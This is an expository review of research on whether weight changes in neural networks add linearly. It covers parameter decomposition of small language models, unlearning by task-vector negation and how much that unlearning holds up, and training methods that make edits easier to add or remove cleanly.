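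I think this reply shows that weight linearity is possible in a network with shared neurons. It doesn't show that training produces such networks, since people designed these by hand.

A decomposition could also satisfy a weaker condition, often called mechanistic faithfulness. For a network with mechanisms A, B and C, this requires only that some set of weights exists for every combination: θ_AB for the network without C, θ_A for A alone, and so on. Weight linearity requires in addition that these weights add, so that θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C. In the threshold example, one could remove B and raise A's contribution from 0.8 to 1.4, which keeps the output at 0.4. This is compatible with the weaker condition but not with weight linearity, because A's weights had to change when B left. Anyone who wants to delete a mechanism by subtracting a fixed vector needs the stronger condition.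 (Confusingly, Bushnaq and colleagues use "mechanistically faithful" for the requirement that any set of parts containing the needed ones is enough. Since their parts also have to sum to the weights, that is closer to the strong version.)

An alternative is to drop the requirement that the parts sum to the original weights. Researchers can train a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates an original layer but has units that are easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced four layers of a small language model with transcoders at once. The best transcoders trained on the original model's internal signals raised the loss by 0.18 when they received those signals, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's slightly wrong outputs. VPD's parts raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. So transcoders can be more accurate in the setting they were trained for, but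 VPD's parts are much less sensitive to changes in the other layers' outputs.

### Decomposing a language model

The model in that comparison has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but not its embeddings. VPD could use up to 38,912 rank-one parts but used 9,972. On average, predicting from a given position in a text needed 205 of those 9,972 parts, or about 2%.

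The table shows the model's loss on new text (lower is better) with different parts in place. Only the first row includes the leftover matrices.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All rank-one parts | 2.72 |
| Unneeded parts scaled down at random | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The first two rows show that the sum is nearly exact, which is the easy requirement. In the last row, the model gives the correct next token about 27% less probability, as a geometric average, than the original does. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training. A small rise in loss can therefore mean a considerable drop in ability, although keeping this much ability with 2% of the parts is still impressive.

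The results are much worse when the combination of parts to remove is chosen to do damage. Bushnaq and colleagues searched the finished decomposition for the most damaging way to remove unneeded parts, wholly or partly. They measured damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are the same.

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
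|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 320 steps the masked model's divergence is far higher, so it must be assigning high probability to the wrong tokens. The decomposition therefore fails by its own definition of "unneeded", though one has to search for the failures.

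Milder tests can make an incomplete explanation look complete. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that raise this to 0.895 when all the other parts are removed. But when an adversary could choose which of the other parts to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six parts promote "her" but do not suppress the mechanisms that favour other words. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 parts.

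It is also unclear whether these are the model's parts or only one possible set. One sign that they are the model's parts is that giving VPD eight times as much capacity barely changed how many parts it used, whereas transcoders used nearly all the capacity they were given. But runs with different random seeds found rather different parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each rank-one part with its closest counterpart from another run, the average cosine similarity was only 0.28, where 1 would mean identical parts. Untrained parts scored 0.01, so the similarity isn't accidental, but it is low. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. Sharkey had told Filan much the same about APD, saying that outside toy models, the best decomposition might just be the shortest and simplest description available.

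### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues think their decomposition should be more robust than it is, but argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In the theoretical designs for circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise. This noise normally cancels out, but an unrestricted adversary can keep every inactive circuit whose noise points one way and remove the other inactive ones, as in the example with 1,000 small changes to a logit. Even a correct decomposition would fail this test. To pass it, VPD would have to count the inactive circuits as important, which would make the description much longer and less useful.

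For this reason they care more about systematic flaws than about masks tuned to a single input. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the parts that matter only in biological texts. This edit isn't tuned to the random noise in a sentence about football, so if it damages that sentence anyway, the decomposition has probably misjudged what the parts do. They propose judging a decomposition by the removals people are likely to make, on the inputs those people care about. This standard suits a researcher making ordinary edits better than an auditor who must consider deliberate tampering.

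The noise argument only partly accounts for the figures in the table. The search had to use the same settings for a batch of 128 sequences, each 512 tokens long, so it could not tailor them to each sentence. A mask that ruins predictions across that much text seems more likely to reflect a systematic flaw than fitted noise. Still, the search could adjust tens of thousands of numbers, so it could have fitted much of the noise in that one batch. Applying the masks to new text would help to tell the two apart, because the damage should mostly disappear if it came from fitted noise.

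Restricting each part to rank one also makes the test stricter. Two parts of the same mechanism might cancel when both are present but do damage when only one is. VPD currently groups parts after training, so the adversary can remove one without the other, and the decomposition has to be robust to that. If VPD grouped them before training, the adversary could only remove them together.

### Do the parts meet at the same neurons?

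According to the threshold objection, problems should arise wherever different parts feed the same neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues did a preliminary check for this in the feed-forward layers. For each pair of parts, they multiplied two quantities: how far the parts write to the same neurons, and how often both are important and strongly active on the same token. They scaled the result so that every part scores 1 with itself. Two parts that share all their neurons but are never important and strongly active on the same token score 0, because neither is active to shift the other's threshold when it matters.

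In the first layer, most pairs of parts scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were between parts in the same group, as expected, and others came from a few parts that overlap with nearly everything. The second layer had many more high scores, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a possible sign that its decomposition went wrong.

They also argue that overlap should be small. If a network uses the same layer to recall which city the Eiffel Tower is in and to do arithmetic with months, interference between the two will produce errors, and training should reduce it. This seems right for mechanisms that are often active together. Mechanisms that are rarely active together seldom interfere during training, so training does less to separate them, and a later edit might activate them at the same time.

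Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude. It measures the opportunity for two parts to interact, not the interaction term. A large overlap at a neuron may make no difference to the output, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

### Removing two parts from one prediction

When an input needs several parts, the decomposition doesn't guarantee how their effects combine. The prompt "< u , v" allows a direct check. The 67-million-parameter model has to use the earlier "<" to predict the closing ">", which it gives a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two parts that contribute most directly to this prediction, one from the third layer and one from the fourth.

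| Parts removed | Probability of ">" | Log-odds of ">" | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.19 | – |
| Fourth-layer part | 0.158 | −1.67 | −1.86 |
| Third-layer part | 0.243 | −1.14 | −1.32 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 | −3.22 |

They report only the probabilities. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a calculation from their figures.

The effects of removing the two parts don't add in probability. Removing them one at a time lowers the probability by 0.389 and 0.304, a total of 0.693, but removing both lowers it by only 0.501. If the effects added, the final probability would be −0.146, which is impossible. The effects nearly add in log-odds, where the separate changes sum to −3.19 and the actual change is −3.22. Adding them on that scale gives a final probability of 0.048, close to the model's 0.046. The interaction term, which is the gap between the summed and actual log-odds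 changes, is about 1% of the joint effect.

The close agreement in log-odds is a little surprising because the two parts don't work entirely in parallel. The third-layer part contributes directly to the output but also feeds the mechanism that activates the fourth-layer part, so one might expect removing it to reduce the fourth-layer part's contribution.

This result covers one prompt and one pair of parts. The log-odds compare ">" with all other tokens together, so they don't measure whether the effects on those other tokens add. The attention layers would be a harder test. Removing the parts that write the second layer's attention output lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, and doing the same in the third layer lowers it to 0.02. The changes in log-odds sum to about −8.5, so if the effects add, removing both sets of parts should lower the probability below 0.0003. But the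 third layer finds the open bracket partly by using information from the second. If the two layers work in sequence, removing both sets should have little more effect than removing one, and the additive prediction would be far too low.

### Editing a model through its parts

If the parts are real, changing one of them should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They chose a part in the third layer that responds to the opening character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads, V, and replaced the direction it writes, U, with one that promotes the letter "o":

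W′ = W − UVᵀ + U_new Vᵀ.

The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". Nobody trained it to do so.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to produce the same behaviour while changing as little as possible in the surrounding 40 tokens. An adapter trained on 10 examples caused less disturbance near emoticons than the manual edit did, but more across ordinary text. One trained on 947 examples caused less disturbance in both. They describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is good evidence that this part does roughly what its label suggests, but not that editing by parts beats ordinary fine-tuning when examples are plentiful.

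A later experiment on the same model had more success with very little data. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a researcher at Goodfire, where much of the VPD team works, tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving English by fine-tuning just one number, the strength of a part labelled as German. Four German tokens were enough to raise the loss on German to the level of random guessing, with little damage to English. LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens.

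The comparison favors the single part, as the researcher acknowledges, because the decomposition had already processed a great deal of German text before anyone chose the part. The training objective mistakenly protected only English, and the adapters usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as a side effect. Adjusting the one German part barely affected French and Spanish but did damage Italian, and a closer look suggested that the part was not purely German despite its label.

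Adjusting 16 parts in an earlier attempt had often ruined the other languages too. Most of those parts had labels about foreign text in general, so the researcher could see the likely cause and drop them, whereas a LoRA adapter has no such labels.

However, the best solution reversed the German part instead of removing it. Removal would mean setting the part's strength to 0, but training made the strength negative, which turned the part against its original function. VPD tests its parts only at strengths between 0 and 1, so it does not guarantee what a reversed part will do on other inputs, including French and Spanish, where the measured results were good.

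### Larger models at lower cost

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, most of it on parts that a given edit won't change. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), decompose only what processes a chosen set of inputs and group everything else into one large part. They extracted the parts of a four-layer transformer that handle CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the published decomposition of that model had needed. They also removed and rewired memorised sequences in a 12-layer transformer, with negligible effects on other inputs.

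Targeting makes the additivity assumption easier to satisfy, because the catch-all part doesn't have to split any further. But a decomposition targeted at CSS, for example, can help someone change how the model handles CSS without explaining the rest of the network, including any mechanisms that other kinds of input would activate.

Both follow-ups involve people or institutions behind the original methods. Christensen and Riggs worked separately on SPD, whose random masks lack VPD's protection against bad combinations. They caution that removing a part does not isolate its causal role, because the result also depends on how the part interacts with everything that remains. This caution applies to all of these experiments.

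## Does subtracting weights remove a dangerous capability?

Parameter decomposition looks for a capability inside a trained model, but researchers have so far tried it only on small models. An approach that takes less compute is to fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted capability and subtract the resulting task vector from the original. Subtraction can undo an edit exactly, but only if someone added that edit separately. Most dangerous capabilities come from pretraining, which doesn't add them as separate edits.

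### Three ways to subtract a vector

Subtracting a separately trained edit τ₁ from a merge restores the earlier weights exactly, even if τ₁ interacted strongly with the other edits, because the interaction disappears with it. This works only if the engineers used plain addition and kept τ₁. TIES changes each edit according to the signs of the others, so removing one edit means redoing the merge without it. To save storage, Zeng and colleagues compress a collection of task vectors into a smaller set of basis vectors, but each vector recovered from that set is approximate, so subtracting it leaves a little of the original edit behind.

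Subtracting an edit τ₁ after further training is not exact in the same sense, because the later change δ depends on τ₁. Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0, and τ₁ raises w₁ to 1. Later training adjusts only w₂ and has to bring the output to 3, so it sets w₂ to 2. Subtracting τ₁ then gives an output of 2, whereas the same training without τ₁ would have given 3. The effects of the two changes add exactly in this model, but the outputs differ because δ was learned with τ₁ in place. If the later data also contained examples of the unwanted capability, δ may even include a second copy of it.

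Neither operation is available for a capability learned in pretraining, because the developer trained on everything together and has no separate vector for that capability. Unlearning by negation therefore requires fine-tuning the model to create a vector τ, then moving the original weights in the opposite direction, to θ₀ − ατ. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes this as extrapolation. Training produced θ₀ and θ₀ + τ, but never θ₀ − ατ.

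The second-order expansion shows what has to hold for this to work. At full strength,

f(θ₀ + τ) − f(θ₀) ≈ gᵀτ + ½ τᵀHτ,

f(θ₀ − τ) − f(θ₀) ≈ −gᵀτ + ½ τᵀHτ.

Adding τ and subtracting it have opposite first-order terms but the same second-order term, ½τᵀHτ. Negation therefore reverses the effect of fine-tuning only when this second-order term is small. The term reflects the nonlinearity of a single edit, not an interaction between edits.

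Judging the results requires a definition of success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should refer only to making a model trained on data D indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained on D without a precisely specified part F. Taking τ₁ out of a merge meets this definition exactly, provided that F is the data used to produce τ₁ and appears nowhere else in training. Negation has no such guarantee, so whether it succeeds must be tested experimentally.

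### The original results

In the 2022 experiments, negation looked better than the alternatives. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic texts among 1,000 samples fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did slightly worse on both measures. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text as badly as possible, eliminated toxic output but raised perplexity above 10 billion, so the model could no longer produce coherent text.

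"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested negation, which subtracts a task's vector of weight changes from the model, on image classification. For the largest CLIP model, negation lowered average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random weight change of the same length lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. The direction of the vector therefore caused nearly all of the forgetting.

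The size of the side effect depends on the benchmark, however. In an image-model comparison in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), negation at half strength lowered accuracy by 22.0 points on the target task and by only 0.6 on ImageNet, but by 4.2 on CIFAR-100, another general image collection. The 2022 experiments also measured only the models' behavior immediately after the edit, not how easily the lost abilities would return.

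### Comparisons with other unlearning methods

Negation did badly in *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark that compares eight unlearning methods with retraining. The benchmark uses 7-billion-parameter language models fine-tuned on news articles or on the Harry Potter books. The memorisation score below measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and the second score measures how well the model answers questions about related material it should still know. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

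| Model | News: memorisation | News: knowledge to keep | Books: memorisation | Books: knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the data | 20.8 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 74.5 |
| Negation | 57.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 64.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subtraction of output probabilities | 19.7 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 63.6 |

Negation preserved the other knowledge because it barely changed the model. Gradient ascent removed everything, which is also far from what retraining does.

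The last row is the most informative about the additivity assumption. Its method uses the same further fine-tuned model as negation, but subtracts the change in token probabilities instead of the change in weights. On the books data, this lowered memorisation from 99.8 to 18.0 with little harm to the model. The fine-tuned model therefore contained the information needed to suppress the text, but subtracting the change in weights did not have the corresponding effect on behaviour.

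The comparison is slightly unfair to negation, because *MUSE* subtracts the weights at a fixed strength of 1, while the strength of the output subtraction is adjustable. The original model could also recite the books almost perfectly, so it had little left to learn from further fine-tuning, which may have produced a very short task vector.

Negation did much better in a newer benchmark. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on one Llama and two Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Negation reduced accuracy on direct questions about the target facts by 59%, 61% and 69% relative to the original models. Its average reduction of 63% was the largest of the six methods, and the next best averaged 54%. Gradient ascent's results varied widely, with reductions from 18% to 72%.

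But the facts were still accessible in other ways. When a question listed several candidate answers and ruled out all but one, negation reduced accuracy by only 26% to 35%. Storing the edited weights at lower precision, as developers often do to save memory, brought back 39% to 66% of the direct answers that negation had suppressed and 78% to 86% of those that gradient ascent had suppressed. Rounding can undo a weight change that is smaller than the rounding step.

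Negation also has a theoretical advantage over gradient ascent, which raises a loss that has no upper limit and can go on damaging the model indefinitely. The task vector used in negation comes from fine-tuning, which lowers a loss that cannot go below zero, so training eventually settles and the vector's size is limited. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task-vector method converges, but warns that damage still builds up when a developer handles one unlearning request after another.

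### An audit of robot skills

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed test so far of how negation affects the skills one wants to keep. The test used a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements and had learned ten household tasks in simulation. A robot's errors can accumulate because each movement changes what its camera sees next, whereas text benchmarks score one answer at a time.

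For each task, they trained a separate expert, subtracted its task vector from the ten-task policy, and ran the resulting policy 20 times on each of the ten tasks. The expert's vector was never a component of the ten-task policy, so subtracting it is extrapolation, not the exact removal of an edit.

At full strength, negation worked as intended for five of the ten skills. Success on the target skill fell to 15% or less, while the other nine kept an average of 58% of their original success. For three other targets, the model still succeeded every time on two and 30% of the time on the third. For the remaining two, success fell to 0% on the target and on every other skill. At a strength of 1.5, subtracting any of the vectors reduced success on all ten skills to 0%.

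Wang and colleagues then chose the best strength for each of the five suppressible skills and repeated the test from new starting positions.

| Skill subtracted | Strength | Target successes | Success kept by the other nine skills | Success rate of the worst-affected skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opening a drawer) | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
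| 5 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

All five edits succeeded completely on their targets, but four also destroyed at least one unrelated skill, and the fifth reduced one from at least 85% to 35%. Testing only the targets would have missed this damage.

The drawer skill also shows that a single edit can have nonlinear effects. The unedited policy almost always opened the drawer. Subtracting the drawer vector at full strength lowered success to 0%, but adding it also lowered success, to 50%. Because both edits reduced success, no change of scale can make their effects opposites. The vector's direction still mattered, since a random change of the same length reduced success by only about 25%.

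Subtracting several vectors at once was worse. With two vectors, scaled down so that the total change stayed about the same length, success on the other skills fell to 10%. With three or more, the whole policy failed. Making two of the vectors orthogonal did not help. The policy still failed at full strength, and at half strength the target skills still succeeded 15% to 40% of the time. We cannot tell from these success rates whether the vectors interacted or whether two tolerable changes added up to more than the policy could tolerate.

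Negation also failed on three other sets of tasks. In one, which involves handling different objects, it suppressed three of four targets but left the other skills with an average success rate of 5.8%. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that these tasks share more movements. The average cosine between task vectors was about 0.013 to 0.014 in every set, so the angle between them again did not predict the damage. In a set of tasks about spatial position, the other skills averaged 61.7%, but mainly because most of the edits had not suppressed their targets either.

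For the drawer skill, Wang and colleagues also compared negation with methods that need training data during removal. All of them brought the target to 0 of 20.

| Method | Average success of the other nine skills |
|---|---|
| No edit | 93.3% |
| Negation | 73.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% |
| NegGrad+ (also trains on the skills to keep) | 66.1% |
| Gradient difference (also trains on the skills to keep) | 88.3% |
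| Retraining without the skill | 95.6% |

Negation compares well here for a method that needs no data or training once the expert vectors exist, but this is the skill on which it worked best. All the evidence comes from simulation, and the full ten-by-ten results come from a single training run. Zero successes in 20 trials is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 16%. Still, the main pattern recurred in a 7-billion-parameter policy of a different design, where negation suppressed all three testable skills and left the others at about 51% success.

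### Suppression is not removal

A model can stop showing a capability while its weights still contain most of what the capability needs. Relearning tests check for this by briefly retraining the edited model on the removed task and comparing its progress with that of a model that never learned the task. If the edited model improves much faster, the edit probably hid the capability instead of deleting it.

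Wang and colleagues ran this test on the drawer skill. After 250 training steps, the edited policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never seen the task succeeded in none. They interpret this as a sign of masking. A stricter comparison would start from a policy retrained on the other nine skills, since general experience with the same robot could also speed up learning.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used a cleaner design to show that even outputs that look perfect don't prove a capability is gone. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on the English half alone. The English-only model is the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved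 almost identically.

When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The three models had nearly the same outputs before the test, so the difference in learning speed must come from what remained in the weights. The same pattern appeared in small models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

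This result suggests distillation as a remedy, because a new model that starts from random weights has no hidden knowledge to recover. Lee and colleagues suppressed a capability with each of three ordinary unlearning methods and then distilled the result into a new model. The distilled models relearned the capability more slowly in every case, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The suppression step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would require labels for all of it.

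Distillation also passes on the suppressed model's flaws. In arithmetic, it helped least when that model had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. Negation was not one of the three methods. A developer could distil a negated model too, but would have to repair any damage to the other skills separately.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise called UNDO. It shrinks the suppressed model's weights θ and mixes in random noise N,

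θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

and then repairs the damaged model by distillation. A larger α leaves less of the old weights in place and so makes relearning slower, but requires more repair. The strongest setting was as resistant to relearning as a model trained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. The method also slowed relearning on WMDP, a set of questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Its price is still far above that of a subtraction, and most of the detailed evidence comes from very small models.

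### Which failures come from nonadditivity?

Several of these failures would occur even if weight changes added perfectly. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. A direct question sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, while an indirect question about the same fact does the reverse. Fine-tuning on direct questions changes only w₁, so subtracting enough of the resulting task vector brings w₁ to 0 and removes the direct answer. The indirect answer remains because the model had two routes to the fact and the task vector covered only one. This fits the gap that Qian and colleagues found between direct questions and questions answered by elimination.

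Fast relearning can also occur in an additive model. Let the output be wx + b, with w = 1, b = 0 and x = 1. An unlearning method that only has to bring the output to 0 can set w to 0 or lower b to −1. If it lowers b, w still contains the capability, and raising b again restores it. The cause is the training objective, which constrains the outputs but not how the weights produce them. The experiment with English and Korean isolates this cause, since the training met its objective almost perfectly and the Korean still came back.

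Even when all effects add exactly, an edit can also damage other skills because, as with merging, it can change the outputs on another task's inputs.

Nonadditivity explains fewer results. Adding and subtracting the drawer vector both lowered success because its effect was nonlinear. In the CLIP experiments described earlier, negation was less thorough in the actual networks than in their linearised copies, probably because even a single edit had a nonlinear effect. Interaction between edits may have contributed to the robot policy's collapse after several subtractions. Making networks more linear could therefore help negation suppress its target, but it would not necessarily block other routes to the same knowledge or slow relearning.

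### Capabilities built from permitted knowledge

A dangerous skill may also have no vector of its own. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that much knowledge in chemistry, biology and computer security has both harmful and beneficial uses. Even after successful unlearning, a model may rebuild a harmful capability by combining harmless knowledge it kept. The paper concludes that unlearning is better suited to deleting identifiable data than to controlling what a model can do.

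In the earlier threshold unit, the output appeared only when both edits were present. If the edits stand for two permitted subjects and the output stands for a dangerous skill, the skill is an interaction between the subjects, and no third vector contains it alone. Removing either subject would remove the skill, but the model would also lose a subject that people want it to know.

Some unwanted behaviours are easier to separate. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-2-7B less toxic. Subtracting the ordinary toxic task vector lowered the model's score on one toxicity test by only 6 points, from 79.1 to 73.1, and lowered its average on four tests of reasoning and knowledge from 35.9 to 31.5. They then removed the directions that the toxic vector shared with the task vectors of seven unrelated fine-tuned models,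 such as one trained on physics. Subtracting only what was left lowered toxicity to 32.1 and kept the average at 34 to 35.

This is good evidence that part of the damage from negation comes from subtracting general skills along with the unwanted one. But toxicity is largely a matter of what a model writes, and a model can write politely without losing any knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the same method could separate a dangerous scientific skill from the science behind it. The method also defines "shared" by directions in the weights, so what counts as shared depends on which other models are used for comparison.

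Shared knowledge also limits the retraining definition of unlearning. Suppose a developer removes every document about a dangerous procedure and retrains, but the retrained model can still work out the procedure from textbooks. An unlearned model that matched the retrained one perfectly would satisfy the definition and still be dangerous. The definition can also require too much. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning. If that data improved the trained model's mathematics in general, unlearning it under this definition has to remove the improvement, even though nobody considers it harmful.

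They accept both consequences because they regard deleting the influence of data and restricting behaviour as different goals. On their view, a lower score on WMDP is evidence of suppression, not of unlearning. One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a leading model to obtain a reference. They reply that researchers should use the best available substitute, such as a smaller retraining study, and say what it can't establish. That makes claims about unlearning clearer, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous capability still has to decide which permitted knowledge the model may keep.

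### When suppression is enough

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, classes negation as a method meant to remove knowledge, but also reviews growing evidence that such methods often only suppress it. It argues that the difference between removal and suppression matters more for some purposes than for others. A legal duty to delete personal data may require removal, while a filter against harmful answers may only need to control what the model writes.

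There is a reasonable case for negation when users can send prompts but cannot change the weights. They cannot retrain the model to recover the capability, so the remaining risk is that some prompt still elicits it. Subtracting a vector from the robot policy took less than a second on an ordinary processor. If the edit damages something important, the developer can undo it exactly by adding the same vector back. Zeng and colleagues report that researchers have applied negation to problems including toxicity, untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination. For most of these, a large reduction is valuable even if some cases remain.

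A dangerous capability leaves less room for error, so the developer would need to test indirect questions as well as direct ones, measure every important skill separately instead of relying on an average, and run these tests on the compressed version that users will receive. Later edits would require further checks. If the developer releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune them, suppression is not enough, because the capability could return quickly. Exact subtraction would then be much safer, but it is possible only if the developer confined the capability to removable weights during training.

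## Can models be trained so that their parts can be added and removed cleanly?

Developers who want to subtract a capability exactly have to plan for it during training. Some methods constrain fine-tuning so that separately trained edits can be added together without interfering with each other. Others reserve certain weights for certain data, so that a developer can later remove what the model learned from that data by deleting those weights. The fine-tuning methods clearly improve addition and negation on image benchmarks. Reserving weights during pretraining has produced better evidence of removal, but only in small models.

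### Training the linearised model

When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues linearised CLIP models after fine-tuning, the models lost much of their accuracy on single tasks. Tangent-space fine-tuning avoids most of that loss by training the linear formula from the start:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀).

Training finds the τ that makes f_lin, not the original network, perform well on the task. Because the output of f_lin is linear in τ, the interaction term is zero for edits of any size. For the earlier two-weight network w₁w₂, f_lin is 1 + Δ₁ + Δ₂, so raising both weights by 0.5 gives exactly the additive prediction of 2.0.

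With the smallest CLIP model, adding eight edits trained this way gave an average accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 71.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting edits lowered accuracy on the target tasks to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. For the largest model, the advantage when adding edits was smaller.

The user has to run the linear formula, because putting the new weights into the original network would bring the nonlinearity back. Both training and use therefore require an extra derivative calculation. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* reports that linearising the largest CLIP model increased its training time on car photographs from 158 to 281 minutes and its peak memory from about 43 to 68 gigabytes.

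Exact additivity doesn't guarantee a better merge. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) repeated the comparison on T5-Large, a language model with about 770 million parameters. The merged linearised model scored 69.4% and the ordinary one 75.4%. The linearised model also kept a smaller share of its single-task accuracy, 79% compared with 85%. As with the CLIP models linearised after fine-tuning, the edits' effects on each other's tasks can explain that loss, but interaction between the edits can't.

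### Penalising effects on other tasks

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, address those unwanted effects directly. They train the linearised model with an added penalty, called τJp (for "τ-Jacobian product"):

loss = L(f_lin(x; θ), y) + λ Σₜ ‖(θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(xₜ; θ₀)‖².

Here L is the ordinary loss on the task being learned, and the xₜ are inputs from other tasks. In a linearised model, the quantity inside the bars is exactly how much the edit changes the output on xₜ. The penalty needs no labels for those inputs, and it uses only one other task per training step to save computation.

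In the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, training on the input (1, 1) also changed the output on another task's input, (1, 0). A strong penalty on that change keeps w₁ fixed, so training reaches its target on (1, 1) by changing only w₂, which doesn't affect the output on (1, 0).

The penalty's benefit is clearest when the edits are added at full strength. For the smallest CLIP model, adding eight linearised edits trained without the penalty gave a score of 55.4%, even though their effects added exactly. With the penalty, the score was 84.2%, close to the 87.8% from training one model on all eight tasks. Tuning the coefficient raised the penalised score only to 84.5%. Negation still needs a tuned coefficient, because without interference it would be best to subtract as much as possible.

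The method also helped two small language models. In a merge of four tasks on T5-small, the penalty raised accuracy on sentiment classification from 57.6% to 92.5%. On GPT-2 small, negating a task vector trained with the penalty reduced the share of toxic outputs from 1.3% to 0.4%, while negating an ordinary task vector reduced it only to 1.1%.

One difficulty is that whoever trains an edit needs sample inputs from the tasks it must leave alone. Yoshida and colleagues tested a case where tasks arrive one at a time, and penalised each edit only for affecting earlier tasks. Accuracy was 83.6%, less than a percentage point below the result with all tasks available. They also improved an existing pair of edits with about 100 steps of extra training, but those edits were already linearised, unlike most adapters shared online.

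### Changing the least sensitive weights

Iurada and colleagues wanted the same protection without data from other tasks and without the cost of linearising. Their method, TaLoS, fine-tunes the ordinary network but freezes most of it:

θ ← θ − γ (c ⊙ ∇L).

Here γ is the step size, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and c has a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each frozen weight. To choose c, TaLoS scores every weight by the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities on the new task's data. It then trains only the lowest-scoring weights, usually 1% to 10% of the total.

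The method relies on the observation that weights with little influence on one task tend to have little influence on others. To check this, Iurada and colleagues used one task's data to find the least sensitive 10% of weights, set them to zero and tested the model on the other tasks. The larger models' accuracy stayed within about 6% of its original level, while the smallest CLIP model's accuracy ranged from 15% lower to 18% higher.

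This observation explains why editing those weights does little harm, but not why the edit teaches the model anything. If the weights did not influence the model's output on any input, training them would not affect the new task either. Iurada and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that many weights that each have a slight influence can together be enough to learn a task.

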